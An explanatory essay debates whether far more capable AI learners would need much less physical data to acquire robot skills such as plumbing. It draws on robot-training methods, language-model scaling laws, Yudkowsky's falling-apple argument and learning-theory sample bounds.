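# Whether Smarter Learners Need Far Less Physical Data

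## The disagreement and the terms it uses

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine acquires a physical skill from data. In older methods, engineers programmed each movement. Robot learning currently takes a great deal of data. Some people who study the future of AI expect that need to shrink to almost nothing once AI systems become far better than people at AI research. Others expect it to persist, however capable the learner. The question is whether such a system would need hours of physical experience to do a plumber's or a nurse's work, or millions of hours.

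Physical data are records of what a body sensed and did in the real world, and what happened next. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The dispute is about how far sample efficiency on physical tasks can rise, and whether greater intelligence would raise it.

### How people teach robots today

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a robot learns for turning sensor readings into movements. For a robot arm pouring water, the readings might be camera images and its current joint angles, and the output would be the joint angles for the next moment.

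Engineers mostly train policies on demonstrations, each of which is one recording of a task. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes the traditional way to make one, teleoperation, in which a person uses controls to move the robot through the task while a computer stores the images and the robot's state. In training, the network receives the images from one moment and predicts the next action. The training program compares that prediction with what the person did and repeatedly adjusts the network to shrink the difference. This is called behavioural cloning, and *RL Token* (2026), a paper on robot training, calls it the dominant way to train general-purpose manipulation policies. The review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) points out that behavioural cloning rewards only fidelity to the demonstrator. The score doesn't measure whether the task succeeded, such as whether water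 ended up in a glass, unless engineers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by attempting the task and being scored on success.

Teleoperation data fit the robot exactly because they are recorded on that robot, but every hour of recording occupies both a robot and a person. Operators often cannot feel what the robot touches, so they move clumsily, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. The robotics institute RAI adds that operators who cannot feel contact also work slowly, and that the policy learns to move at the same slow pace.

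Handheld grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot. In *Universal Manipulation Interface*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a 780-gram plastic gripper with a trigger and a GoPro camera. The parts cost $73, and the camera and accessories cost another $298. A person can carry the gripper into any kitchen and do the task with it. Software works out the gripper's path from the video and the camera's motion sensors. The robot that later runs the policy has the same fingers and the same camera in the same place, so the images it receives look almost identical to those in the recordings. Policies trained on varied recordings succeeded in 70% of tests in unfamiliar settings. A gripper is still clumsier than a bare hand, and a human arm holding one moves differently from a robot arm.

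Video from a camera worn on a person's head is cheaper still. It is only partly physical data, because it shows a body acting but does not record forces or robot commands, and software has to infer the hand's movements from the images.

*Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (Jang, 2026) gives rough sizes for the data that robotics firms now train on. The exact mix varies by firm.

| Kind of recording | Rough amount in 2026 | Main drawback |
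|---|---|---|
| Video from a camera on a person's head | 1–9 million hours | No forces or robot commands |
| Handheld-gripper data | 100,000–900,000 hours | Less dexterous than a bare hand |
| Teleoperation, on various robots | 10,000–90,000 hours | Ties up a robot and an operator |
| High-quality demonstrations on the exact robot | 1–9 hours | Specific to that hardware |

Firms use large amounts of data for pretraining and small amounts for fine-tuning. Pretraining is a first round of training on a broad body of data, before any particular task. Fine-tuning then changes the pretrained model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to suit one robot or one task. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, the largest pooled robot datasets hold about a million episodes, while fine-tuning takes tens to hundreds of demonstrations on the target robot. The network is usually trained first on images and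 text from the web, so it can recognise a wrench before it has any record of a robot holding one. Engineers call a network trained this way a vision-language-action model.

Jang used to believe that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. Jang now thinks that other kinds of broad data can supply the generality, and that a small amount of data from the robot itself is enough to teach control. So a firm may collect millions of hours of data even if its next skill needs far less.

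### Why physical data is scarce

Language models could be trained on text that already existed. Potter cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text, and finds no equivalent for robots. In *EgoDex*, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the same observation about dexterous handling of objects. To help fill the gap, they recorded about 800 hours of people doing 200 tasks, with hand tracking. The gap exists because text accumulates as people write for each other, while hardly anyone has had reason to record physical details such as how hard a plumber pulls on a wrench.

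Most of what the internet holds on such work is description. Even video leaves out much of what matters. RAI gives the example of a stuck bolt. The torque on it keeps rising while nothing visibly moves, so a policy trained only on images will place the wrench correctly and then fail to pull. Similarly, a hand resting on a bottle cap can look the same as a hand squeezing it hard, whatever the video's resolution.

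The best-known measure of the shortage comes from the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, who estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of teleoperated robot data came to about one year. Goldberg inferred that, at current rates of collection, a robot dataset as large as the model's was 100,000 years away.

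That figure assumes that data is collected at a constant rate and that a robot needs as much of it as a chatbot. The second assumption is close to the point in dispute. The figure is also dated. Jang's numbers for 2026 come to between one and ten years of round-the-clock teleoperation, but roughly 100 to 1,000 years of head-camera video. Goldberg considered video too imprecise for robot learning because software could not recover exact finger movements from it. Firms now pretrain on it anyway, and this has worked well enough to change Jang's mind. If video counts, the gap is closer to a few hundredfold than to a hundred thousandfold.

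Robots already at work do not supply the missing data. Most industrial robots repeat one weld or one spray pattern all day, and Goldberg notes that companies save little of the data. More such repetitive data would not help much. In the studies that *Neuro Inspired Robotics* reviews, extra demonstrations of one object in one scene stop being useful after about fifty, while new scenes, objects and tasks keep improving the result. Someone has to seek out that variety. Letting robots learn by trial is also slow, and every attempt adds wear. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* contrasts this with language models, which can fail at a maths problem thousands of times with little harm, whereas a car cannot practise driving that way.

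### Where physical skill could slow things down

A software intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress driven by AI doing AI research, with little new hardware. AI systems become good enough to replace a company's researchers and find better ways to train AI. The next generation does research better still, and the cycle speeds up, all inside a data centre. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Tom Davidson, places broad deployment after the build-up and the explosion itself, as a third phase in which AI learns thousands of jobs across the economy, such as plumbing and nursing. An AI just out of the explosion would have trained mainly for research and would start with little data on most other work.

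The need for physical data might slow physical automation. A new training method for language models can be tested with only computers, while testing plumbing requires pipes. Forethought's earlier research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts that physical automation will start later than the automation of thinking and go more slowly, partly because physical data is expensive to gather.

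Data is only one of the things that could slow progress in robotics. The same note points out that even perfect humanoid robots would take years to produce in the millions. Hands are also a weak point. Inference Magazine compares the roughly 17,000 touch receptors of a human hand with two robot hands that have 17 and 94 touch sensors. A perfect learner would face those limits too. The narrower dispute over data is about how much recorded experience a very capable AI would still need before it could do a competent day's work, given robots with adequate bodies.

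### Who expects what

Davidson expects automated researchers to invent a learning method (the procedure that turns data into skill, not the trained model it produces) that needs no more examples of a job than a person does, and perhaps fewer. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicts a more abrupt change, to a new kind of AI that is closer to the brain than to a language model and would need no robotics research. He writes, "Future powerful AI will already be a good robotics algorithm!" A person gets good at operating an unfamiliar teleoperated robot within a few hours, and Byrnes sees no reason why such an AI could not do the same.

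On the other side, Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that skill requires practice, that AI companies lack the data to practise most things on, and that better sample efficiency does not help where the relevant data does not exist. Reed's main examples are tasks like running a large company, where the data depends on how other people react. A pipe joint is an easier case, because a robot can at least practise on one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focuses on present methods, observing in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that millions of hours of demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work.

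Many roboticists also consider data central but disagree about what else is necessary. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* recounts a May 2025 debate on whether data will solve the field's problems. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued that robots become adaptable and robust through experience at scale. Aude Billard, Leslie Kaelbling and Frank Park replied that robots also need mathematical models of motion and force, with Billard arguing this partly because real-world data is so scarce. Rodney Brooks is more pessimistic than any of them. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he expects the money now going into training humanoid robots to fail to make them dexterous. These researchers have decades of experience with robots, so their judgement deserves a lot of weight on present methods, though less on a learner that nobody has built yet.

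Both camps see weaknesses in current AI methods. Patel and Byrnes use the same example, a person who learns to work a teleoperated robot in hours. Patel takes it to show how inefficiently today's AI learns, while Byrnes takes it to show that one general design can work out a new robot without a research project. But Byrnes also thinks that language models make up for a missing core of intelligence with huge amounts of computing power and engineering, and Davidson grants that current methods need a lot of data. Patel and Byrnes disagree about what comes next. Byrnes thinks the human brain proves that a far better learning algorithm exists, and that someone will find it. Patel leaves open whether automated researchers, themselves inefficient learners, could solve the problem. Transformer's news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the disagreement as largely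 about timing. One side thinks the world could begin to change within months of AI improving itself, and the other thinks it would take five years, twenty, or more.

### The efficient-learner argument

Laid out as premises, the case for expecting very little physical data runs as follows, with the data-bound reply after each.

1. People learn new physical skills from little data. *Reply:* that count omits their prior, meaning everything they knew or assumed before the first attempt, whether from years of moving about or from evolution.
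2. They owe this to a general ability to learn, and not mainly to bodily knowledge. *Reply:* bodily knowledge does most of the work, and an AI trained on text and code does not have it.
3. Advanced AI will have that general ability, or a better one. *Reply:* nobody can develop such a learner, or tell whether it works, without plenty of real physical tasks to try it on.
4. No hard minimum of physical data stands in the way. *Reply:* some facts about friction, weight and give come only from contact, and no amount of thinking replaces the contact.

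If all four hold, an advanced AI with a suitable body should pick up a new physical skill in hours or less.

The two sides nearly agree on the first premise, provided it counts only practice at the new skill itself. The second is easier to dispute. Byrnes supports it by noting that people invented both computers and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah. This is good evidence of a general ability to learn ideas, but less direct evidence about manual skill, since our ancestors were already climbing, throwing and making tools while they evolved.

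Still, a failure of the second premise would not settle the dispute in favor of the data-bound side. Bodily knowledge might take an enormous amount of data to acquire but need to be acquired only once, because engineers can copy a trained network into every robot with a similar body, whereas each child has to learn to use its hands from scratch. A failure of the fourth premise would be harder to overcome. If a task requires a minimum amount of physical data, a more intelligent learner can approach that minimum but not go below it. The dispute would then depend on whether the minimum for a task like fitting a pipe is ten minutes of contact or ten thousand hours.

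## What "learning from less data" and "smarter" can mean

Whether learning to make a pipe joint takes ten minutes of practice or ten thousand hours depends partly on which hours one counts, how well the learner has to do the job, and what it knew beforehand.

An exact definition of sample efficiency has to fix the last two. Let n(e, p) be the smallest number of samples that a learner starting from prior p needs to bring its error on a task down to e. The smaller n is, the more sample-efficient the learner. Changing e alone can change n a lot. A teenager who has just passed a driving test crashes more often than a robot-taxi company could tolerate, so n is much smaller for passing the test than for running a taxi. Changing p matters just as much, which is why robot networks usually start from pretrained weights rather than random ones.

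Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, compare the data efficiency of two learning methods. They estimate how much data the usual method would need to match the new one, then divide by the amount the new one used. A method that learns from 100 hours of data what the usual method learns from 500 is five times as data-efficient.

Then there is the question of which hours to count. Marginal data are the extra data a learner needs for one more skill, given everything it has already learned. Total data are all the data it has ever used, including whatever came before the skill. Suppose a learner has P hours of earlier experience and needs m more hours for each new skill. Learning k skills then costs

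P + k·m

hours, and the average per skill is

P/k + m.

As the number of skills grows, the average goes from nearly all P to nearly all m. This is a simplification, because m varies between skills and tends to fall as skills accumulate. For example, someone who drives a car needs little practice to drive a van. P also need not be physical, since an AI that has read most of the internet has an enormous P in text. The dispute is about how much of P and m has to come from a body in contact with the world.

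### The teenage driver

The standard example is a teenager learning to drive. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says this takes about 20 hours of practice on top of some 16 years of life. Sixteen years contain roughly 90,000 waking hours, so m is 20 and P is 90,000. If the teenager had learned nothing else, driving would have taken 90,020 hours. But those years also taught walking, catching, judging what a stranger at a crossing intends to do, and many other skills. Spread over 1,000 skills, the average is 90 + 20, or 110 hours per skill.

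By 2026 Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla owners had driven about 10 billion miles using the company's supervised self-driving software. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla.

| What one counts for the teenager | Waymo's hours are larger by | Tesla's hours are larger by |
|---|---|---|
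| 20 hours of practice | about 330,000 times | about 17 million times |
| 90,000 waking hours of life | about 75 times | about 3,700 times |

Patel estimates the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times, even with the earlier years counted. Tesla's mileage fits that range but Waymo's road mileage does not, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Mileage is a rough measure of training data because a company doesn't have to train on every mile its cars record.

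Comparing the 20 hours with a fleet's mileage sets a person's marginal data against a machine's total data. It shows only that earlier experience helps, which nobody disputes. Patel's comparison of totals is fairer and, if anything, favors the machines, because it counts all of childhood as driving experience. It supports the claim that people learn to drive competently with less experience than today's systems use, but it does not show why they can.

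Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of practice with a fleet's mileage is unfair, and instead imagines giving any known general learning method the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes argues that no known method would become a human-level driver this way, because if one could, somebody would have used it, as that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. This comparison keeps the data roughly equal on both sides, so it bears directly on the learning method. But it doesn't estimate the size of the gap, and it rests on an experiment that nobody has run.

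Defenders of current deep learning reply to both that most of the striking ratios come from comparing an experienced brain with a network that started from nothing. They add that the network in a car is tiny. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters (weights) at four bits each, while the human brain has around 150 trillion synapses. If a synapse is equivalent to about one parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is nearly 5,000 times larger. Larger networks need less data, so on this view a much bigger one, perhaps practising inside a world model, could learn to drive from far less experience, but it would not fit in the car.

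Byrnes rejects this explanation, and also the suggestion that such a system would merely cost too much to train. The size argument has a gap, because a company could train a huge network in a data centre to find out whether it learns from less data, without being limited by a car's computer. Still, the claim about size can be tested against existing evidence.

Patel separately compares the marginal data that people and AIs need for each new skill. An educated programmer does not need 100 professors to learn one more programming language, but an AI, even after pretraining, seems to need at least hundreds of experts writing examples for each new skill. Patel's evidence is mostly the job listings of data firms such as Mercor and Surge, which do not measure m directly. This comparison matters most for automation, because an AI that has to learn thousands of jobs needs P once and m thousands of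 times.

### Four ways to be smarter

"Smarter" is as ambiguous as "less data". It can mean a larger network, a better learning method, more prior knowledge or more thinking per observation, and each would reduce the need for data in a different pattern.

A larger network should reduce the data needed by a roughly fixed factor, because it has more weights to capture a pattern but learns from each example in the same way as before. A software intelligence explosion would provide little of this gain, since by definition it adds little hardware.

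A better learning method lowers n for the same prior and the same network. It could reduce both P and m, limited only by the minimum the task itself requires. Davidson and Byrnes expect AI to learn jobs from as little data as people do, mainly because they expect this kind of improvement.

Prior knowledge reduces m but adds to P. The reduction in m is large for tasks that resemble earlier ones and close to zero for facts that earlier experience didn't cover. For example, a plumber with thirty years of experience still has to put a wrench on a corroded valve to find out how badly it has seized.

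More thinking per observation means using more computing power on each record. The learner can go over a record again, generate variations on it, or practise in a world model built from it. The amount of data this saves should grow with computing power, then level off as less remains to be learned from the record.

People who expect superhuman AI to learn plumbing in an afternoon often don't specify which of these meanings they intend. The claim is easiest to check when "smarter" means a larger network, because researchers have measured how size and data trade off in language models.

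### What an unlimited network would save

Patel argues, with a few lines of algebra, that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed by only about a factor of ten. Patel is responding to the argument that if the brain has 100 trillion synapses and the largest AI models have about 5 trillion parameters, another one or two orders of magnitude might bring AI to human sample efficiency.

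It starts from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a language model called Chinchilla. The paper fitted one formula to the results of over 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of unfamiliar text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added because the network is finite, and B/D^b is the loss added because the data is finite. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to the runs.

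1. Begin with a model that has the lowest loss possible for its computing budget. Training takes about 6·N·D operations, so on a fixed budget a network that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% less data.
2. Making the network 1% larger shrinks the size penalty by about a per cent of itself. Using 1% less data raises the data penalty by about b per cent of itself. At the best split these changes cancel, so a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b.
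3. The size penalty is therefore b/a times the data penalty, and the two add up to (1 + b/a)·B/D^b.
4. Now let N grow without limit. The size penalty vanishes. To end up with the same loss as before, the model can afford a larger data penalty, so the data can shrink to an amount D′ at which B/D′^b = (1 + b/a)·B/D^b.
5. B cancels, leaving D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the balance in step 2 with calculus and notes that a and b are nearly equal in practice. The two penalties are therefore about the same size at the best split, so the data penalty could roughly double without raising the total if the other were removed. The data penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the amount of data, so it doubles when the data is cut to about an eighth.

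The original constants, a = 0.339 and b = 0.285, give a saving of 8.5 times. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and their corrected values, 0.348 and 0.366, give 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) set both exponents to 0.353, which also gives 7.1. New training runs by Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, produced quite different exponents, 0.283 and 0.435, which give 8.5 again. Patel's "about ten" is therefore slightly high, which makes the argument slightly stronger than Patel made it.

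Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the corrected formula, its size penalty and data penalty each add about 0.08 to a floor of 1.82. A model with unlimited parameters would have no size penalty, so it could reach the same loss with a data penalty of 0.16, which would take about 190 billion tokens. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, almost a thousand times fewer than even this model would need.

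### How far the limit holds

The derivation assumes that the model began at the best split between size and data, but most models don't. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected figures for 257 models. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, but the median is 1,040 for ordinary models of 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those of 10 to 100 billion. Companies train small models on this much data because small models are cheaper to run. This makes the size penalty much larger than the data penalty, so there is more to gain from a bigger network. By the corrected formula, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 30 for a model with 30 billion parameters and 210 tokens per parameter, and by a factor of about 100 for one with 5 billion parameters and 1,040 tokens per parameter.

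This supports defenders of deep learning in the case of self-driving cars, which have small networks and plentiful data. If driving follows a similar law, network size could explain a good part of the gap between these cars and a teenager learning to drive. Size is a weaker explanation for the largest models in data centres, which don't have to fit in a car.

A more serious problem is that the formula fits worst when parameters are unlimited and data is limited. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the losses were far higher than the formula predicted. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, deliberately tested these conditions with five model sizes and four amounts of text. Because the Chinchilla formula adds its two penalties, it implies that extra data helps a small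 model as much as a large one, but in their runs it helped the large one more. They proposed a formula in which size and data interact, and its typical error on results not used to fit it was about a fifth of Chinchilla's. In their formula, too, some loss remains that only more data can remove, however large the network. The saving is therefore still finite, but there is no reason to expect exactly 7 or 8.

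The constants are also uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for alternative constants that matched the results of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. When extrapolated to much larger models, the alternatives gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of between 14 and 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the formula's forecasts got worse the further they extended beyond the runs used to fit it. Patel's argument is more robust than most forecasts of this kind because it needs only the two exponents. Across the 95% ranges that Qin and colleagues give for their exponents, the saving runs from about 6 to 13 times. A thousandfold saving would require both exponents to be about 0.1 if they were equal, and none of the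 four fits has an exponent below 0.28.

All of these exponents describe text. Records of hands and tools may have different exponents, and if those are smaller, a larger network would save more data. The formula also describes only one family of networks, trained from random weights with the usual method on fresh text seen once. It limits what size can do under those conditions and doesn't apply to other training methods.

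### What better training has saved so far

For years AI companies had little reason to look for methods that save data, because text was plentiful and computing power was not. That has begun to change. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computing power. The usual approach, repeating the text and enlarging the network, soon failed. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than their 600-million-parameter one because it memorised its training text instead of learning patterns that applied to new text. The usual approach therefore cannot achieve even the data saving that the Chinchilla formula predicts.

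The remedy was weight decay, an old technique that constantly pulls a network's weights towards zero, which discourages memorising. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, larger models kept improving, and the projected limit was 2.29 times as data-efficient as the best the usual method could do. They then built ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. This raised the projected limit to 5.17 times, and an ensemble of five networks reached 3.75 times in practice.

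Others have since gone further along the same lines. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. Xu and colleagues got a smaller gain, about 1.3 times, by also training the network on text with random words hidden.

Extra thinking about the same text has run into limits sooner. Qin and colleagues trained models on repeated text and on paraphrases of it, and worked out how much fresh text each was worth. The value levelled off, and did so earlier in larger models. For a 600-million-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted law implies that endless repetition is worth at most about five times the original text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) also finds that a fixed stock of text limits both the useful size of a model and the useful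 number of repeats, but that strong weight decay and ensembles can raise the size limit.

It is unclear how well these savings would hold up in the largest models. Kim and colleagues project that theirs would persist with more data, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and leading models train on tens of trillions. Qin and colleagues found that repetition helped less as models grew. Multiplying the 8.5-fold saving from unlimited size by the 5.17-fold saving from better training gives 44, which is generous because it probably counts some of the benefit of larger networks twice. Patel puts the human advantage at thousands to millions of times and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. If so, the rest of the advantage has to come from prior knowledge or from a learning method nobody has found yet. Patel thinks that neither the genome nor the senses hold enough to make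 up the difference, which would leave the learning method.

The largest saving that Kim and colleagues report was in marginal data. They took Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, while the standard procedure with the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving, part of which came from using smaller training batches and repeating text. The marginal data, m, fell by more than an order of magnitude, and P didn't change. This was written mathematics, where a model already trained on internet text has plenty to build on. But a robotics firm that wanted its machines to learn thousands of skills would gain more from a cut like that in m than from the same proportional cut in P, once k·m exceeded P.

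## The least data any learner needs

The data savings in language models came from particular training methods, and a better method might save more. But learning theory sets a minimum amount of data that every possible method needs. This minimum is large for a learner that knows little and becomes small as prior knowledge grows.

### The falling apple

The best-known claim about how little data a superintelligence would need comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the story, people on Earth have an average IQ of 140. Stars across the galaxy begin to flicker, sending Earth about four million bits over about six weeks. More messages follow, ten years apart. From the few pictures in these messages, physicists work out how many dimensions the senders' world has and much of its physics.

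Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of the evidence of the senses. A perfect Bayesian reasoner gives every hypothesis a probability and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. Yudkowsky writes that such a reasoner, watching a falling apple through a webcam, would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but the reasoner would be considering it.

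The computational physicist titotal (2023) replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that far too many laws fit the same frames. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Both ideas are simpler than Newton's law, which needs an enormous unseen mass below the picture. A video of two apples would even count against Newton, because they fall side by side without visibly attracting each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. To detect such a pull between two balls, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball and a casing to keep out the wind.

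More frames of the same fall would not help much either. Once a learner has worked out that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. titotal also admitted that the apple and grass in the post's images were computer-generated, using software that contained neither theory of gravity.

One good objection from readers of the post was that everyday observations that support Newton's law support general relativity equally well, so the choice between them depends on which is simpler. Einstein's equations are short to state, though hard to compute with, and they might look natural to a mind that had spent lifetimes on curved geometry. titotal answered that they look natural only to someone who already knows about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, neither of which can be seen in three frames.

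Another objection was that a picture contains much more than motion. It also shows shadows, colours and light bending through water drops, and the existence of an apple is evidence about chemistry. One reader guessed that the known laws of physics would fit in less than a kilobyte, while a few images hold megabytes. But that comparison leaves out most of the information needed to get from the laws to the pixels, because a hypothesis also has to specify a camera, a planet, apples and the particular patch of grass. An ideal reasoner with only three frames might prefer less elegant laws that lead to the pixels more directly.

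Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate having a hypothesis in mind from knowing that it is true. Yudkowsky claims only that the reasoner would have general relativity in mind as a hypothesis, which a good enough mathematician could do without seeing any frames. titotal disputes that the reasoner would have good grounds to believe it.

The same difference arises when a robot has to turn a stiff valve. A list of 100 possible friction values will easily include one close to the right value, but finding out which one takes evidence from that valve. Yudkowsky himself says that one new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity reveals nothing about it. Picking one of 100 equally likely values therefore takes at least 6.6 bits on average, and those bits must depend on the friction. titotal compares data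 that lacks such bits to the output of a 400-megapixel camera with the lens cap on.

### Why every learner needs a prior

Suppose a robot has 100 jars in front of it. Each lid opens either clockwise or anticlockwise, and the robot tries 50 of them. If every possible pattern of lids is equally likely, the robot learns nothing about the rest from the first 50. For every pattern in which jar 51 opens clockwise, there is an equally likely one that differs only in that jar. However smart the robot is, it can predict the remaining lids no better than by flipping a coin, which would get half of them right on average.

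The no-free-lunch theorem, a standard result in textbooks such as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), generalizes this. For any learning method that has seen fewer than half of the possible cases, there is some task that another method could do perfectly and on which this one has a substantial chance of doing badly. A robot with 30 yes-or-no sensors can meet about a billion cases, so it could not learn in practice without a prior. People open unfamiliar jars easily because they expect lids to be alike, and nearly all real lids are.

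No learner can be good at learning everything. One learner does better than another in this world because its assumptions fit this world better. A very general assumption is that simpler explanations are more likely, and Ray Solomonoff turned it into an exact, ideal predictor in the 1960s. His method, Solomonoff induction, starts with every computer program and gives a program K bits long a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. It drops any program that gets an observation wrong and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest.

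One can bound the number of mistakes in a few steps, if the world contains no chance:

1. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces everything the predictor will ever observe. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−K) and keeps it forever, because it is never wrong.
2. The predictor therefore gives the whole true sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K), however long the sequence is.
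3. That probability is the product of the probabilities it gave to each true bit in turn. Every time it gave the true bit less than one half, the product more than halved.
4. This can happen at most K times.

If a one-kilobyte program, or about 8,000 bits, generates the world, the ideal predictor will never make more than 8,000 wrong guesses. Solomonoff's bound also covers worlds that involve chance. In those worlds, the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all steps, has an expected total of at most K·ln(2)/2, where K is now the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. For a K of 8,000, that limit is about 2,800.

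This is a very strong result, but it guarantees a robot less than it seems to. K has to cover everything that shows up in the observations, including the state of every valve the robot will touch, as well as the laws of physics. The bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, so a robot that meets its first badly seized valve on day 400 can still be wrong about it. Finally, the bound applies to prediction, but a robot also has to act, and its actions change what it observes.

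Nobody can build the ideal predictor, because some programs run forever without producing anything and no general procedure can tell which ones. Even a version restricted to programs of up to 1,000 bits would have to try more than 10^301 of them, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. This is why Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine infinite computing power. A real learner needs shortcuts to find good hypotheses and will miss some that the ideal predictor would find. Nobody knows how close it could come to the ideal. Einstein found general relativity without trying 10^301 alternatives, so good shortcuts exist for at least some problems.

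### How many samples it takes

Learners that choose from a limited set of rules are easier to analyse. Let H be the number of rules under consideration, e the share of cases the learner may get wrong, and d the chance that it ends up with a worse rule than that. Assume that one of the rules is exactly right and that the learner sees random cases with the correct answers. Then it needs at most

n = (ln H + ln(1/d)) / e

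samples. The proof, which *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) sets out, is short:

1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a share e of cases. One random sample fails to expose a bad rule with a probability of at most 1 − e.
2. All n samples fail to expose it with a probability of at most (1 − e)^n, which is less than exp(−e·n).
3. There are at most H bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most H·exp(−e·n).
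4. Setting this equal to d and solving for n gives the formula.

*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) expresses the size of the set in bits, which makes H easier to picture. A rule with 100 adjustable numbers, each stored in 10 bits, takes 1,000 bits to specify, so there are 2^1000 such rules. The table applies this to an error of 1% and a confidence of 95% (e = 0.01 and d = 0.05). The times assume that a robot needs ten seconds of contact per sample.

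| Rules still under consideration | Samples | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 2^1000 | about 69,600 | 193 hours |
| 2^100 | about 7,200 | 20 hours |
| 2^20 | about 1,700 | under 5 hours |
| Two, which differ in 1 case in 100 | about 300 | 50 minutes |

The last row comes from a direct calculation. Only 1 case in 100 can tell the two rules apart, so the chance of seeing no such case in n samples is 0.99^n, which falls to 5% at about 300. (The formula gives 369, because it is slightly cautious.)

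A better prior shrinks the ln H term. If a learner considers some rules more likely than others, ln(1/p) replaces ln H, where p is the probability it gave to the correct rule beforehand. A learner that started out nearly certain of the right rule would pay almost nothing for this term. It would still have to pay ln(1/d)/e, or about 300 samples, to check the rule against random cases. Going from 2^1000 rules to that minimum cuts the data by a factor of about 230. This is far more than an unlimited network saved in the language models, and it comes entirely from knowing more at the start. (Certifying a very low failure rate runs into the same term, since showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure.)

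These numbers could be too low or too high. They are too low if no rule under consideration is exactly right, or if the answers are noisy, because the learner then has to distinguish a rule that is wrong 20% of the time from one that is wrong 21% of the time. The standard guarantee then divides by e² rather than e, and with 2^20 rules it requires about 350,000 samples instead of 1,700.

The formula's estimates are too high if a sample contains more than one right-or-wrong answer. A robot that turns a valve for ten seconds gets thousands of readings of force and position. If rival rules predict different readings every time, a handful of attempts can eliminate nearly all of them. The formula also assumes that samples arrive at random, as they do for a passive learner, but a plumber looking for a leak chooses what to check.

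### Choosing what to try

Suppose a robot needs to find the least force that keeps a wet glass from slipping, and the answer is between 0 and 20 newtons. If the robot tries forces at random, it learns little from most trials, because they are far above or below the threshold. Finding the threshold to within 1% of the range takes roughly 100 attempts, because one of them has to land about that close.

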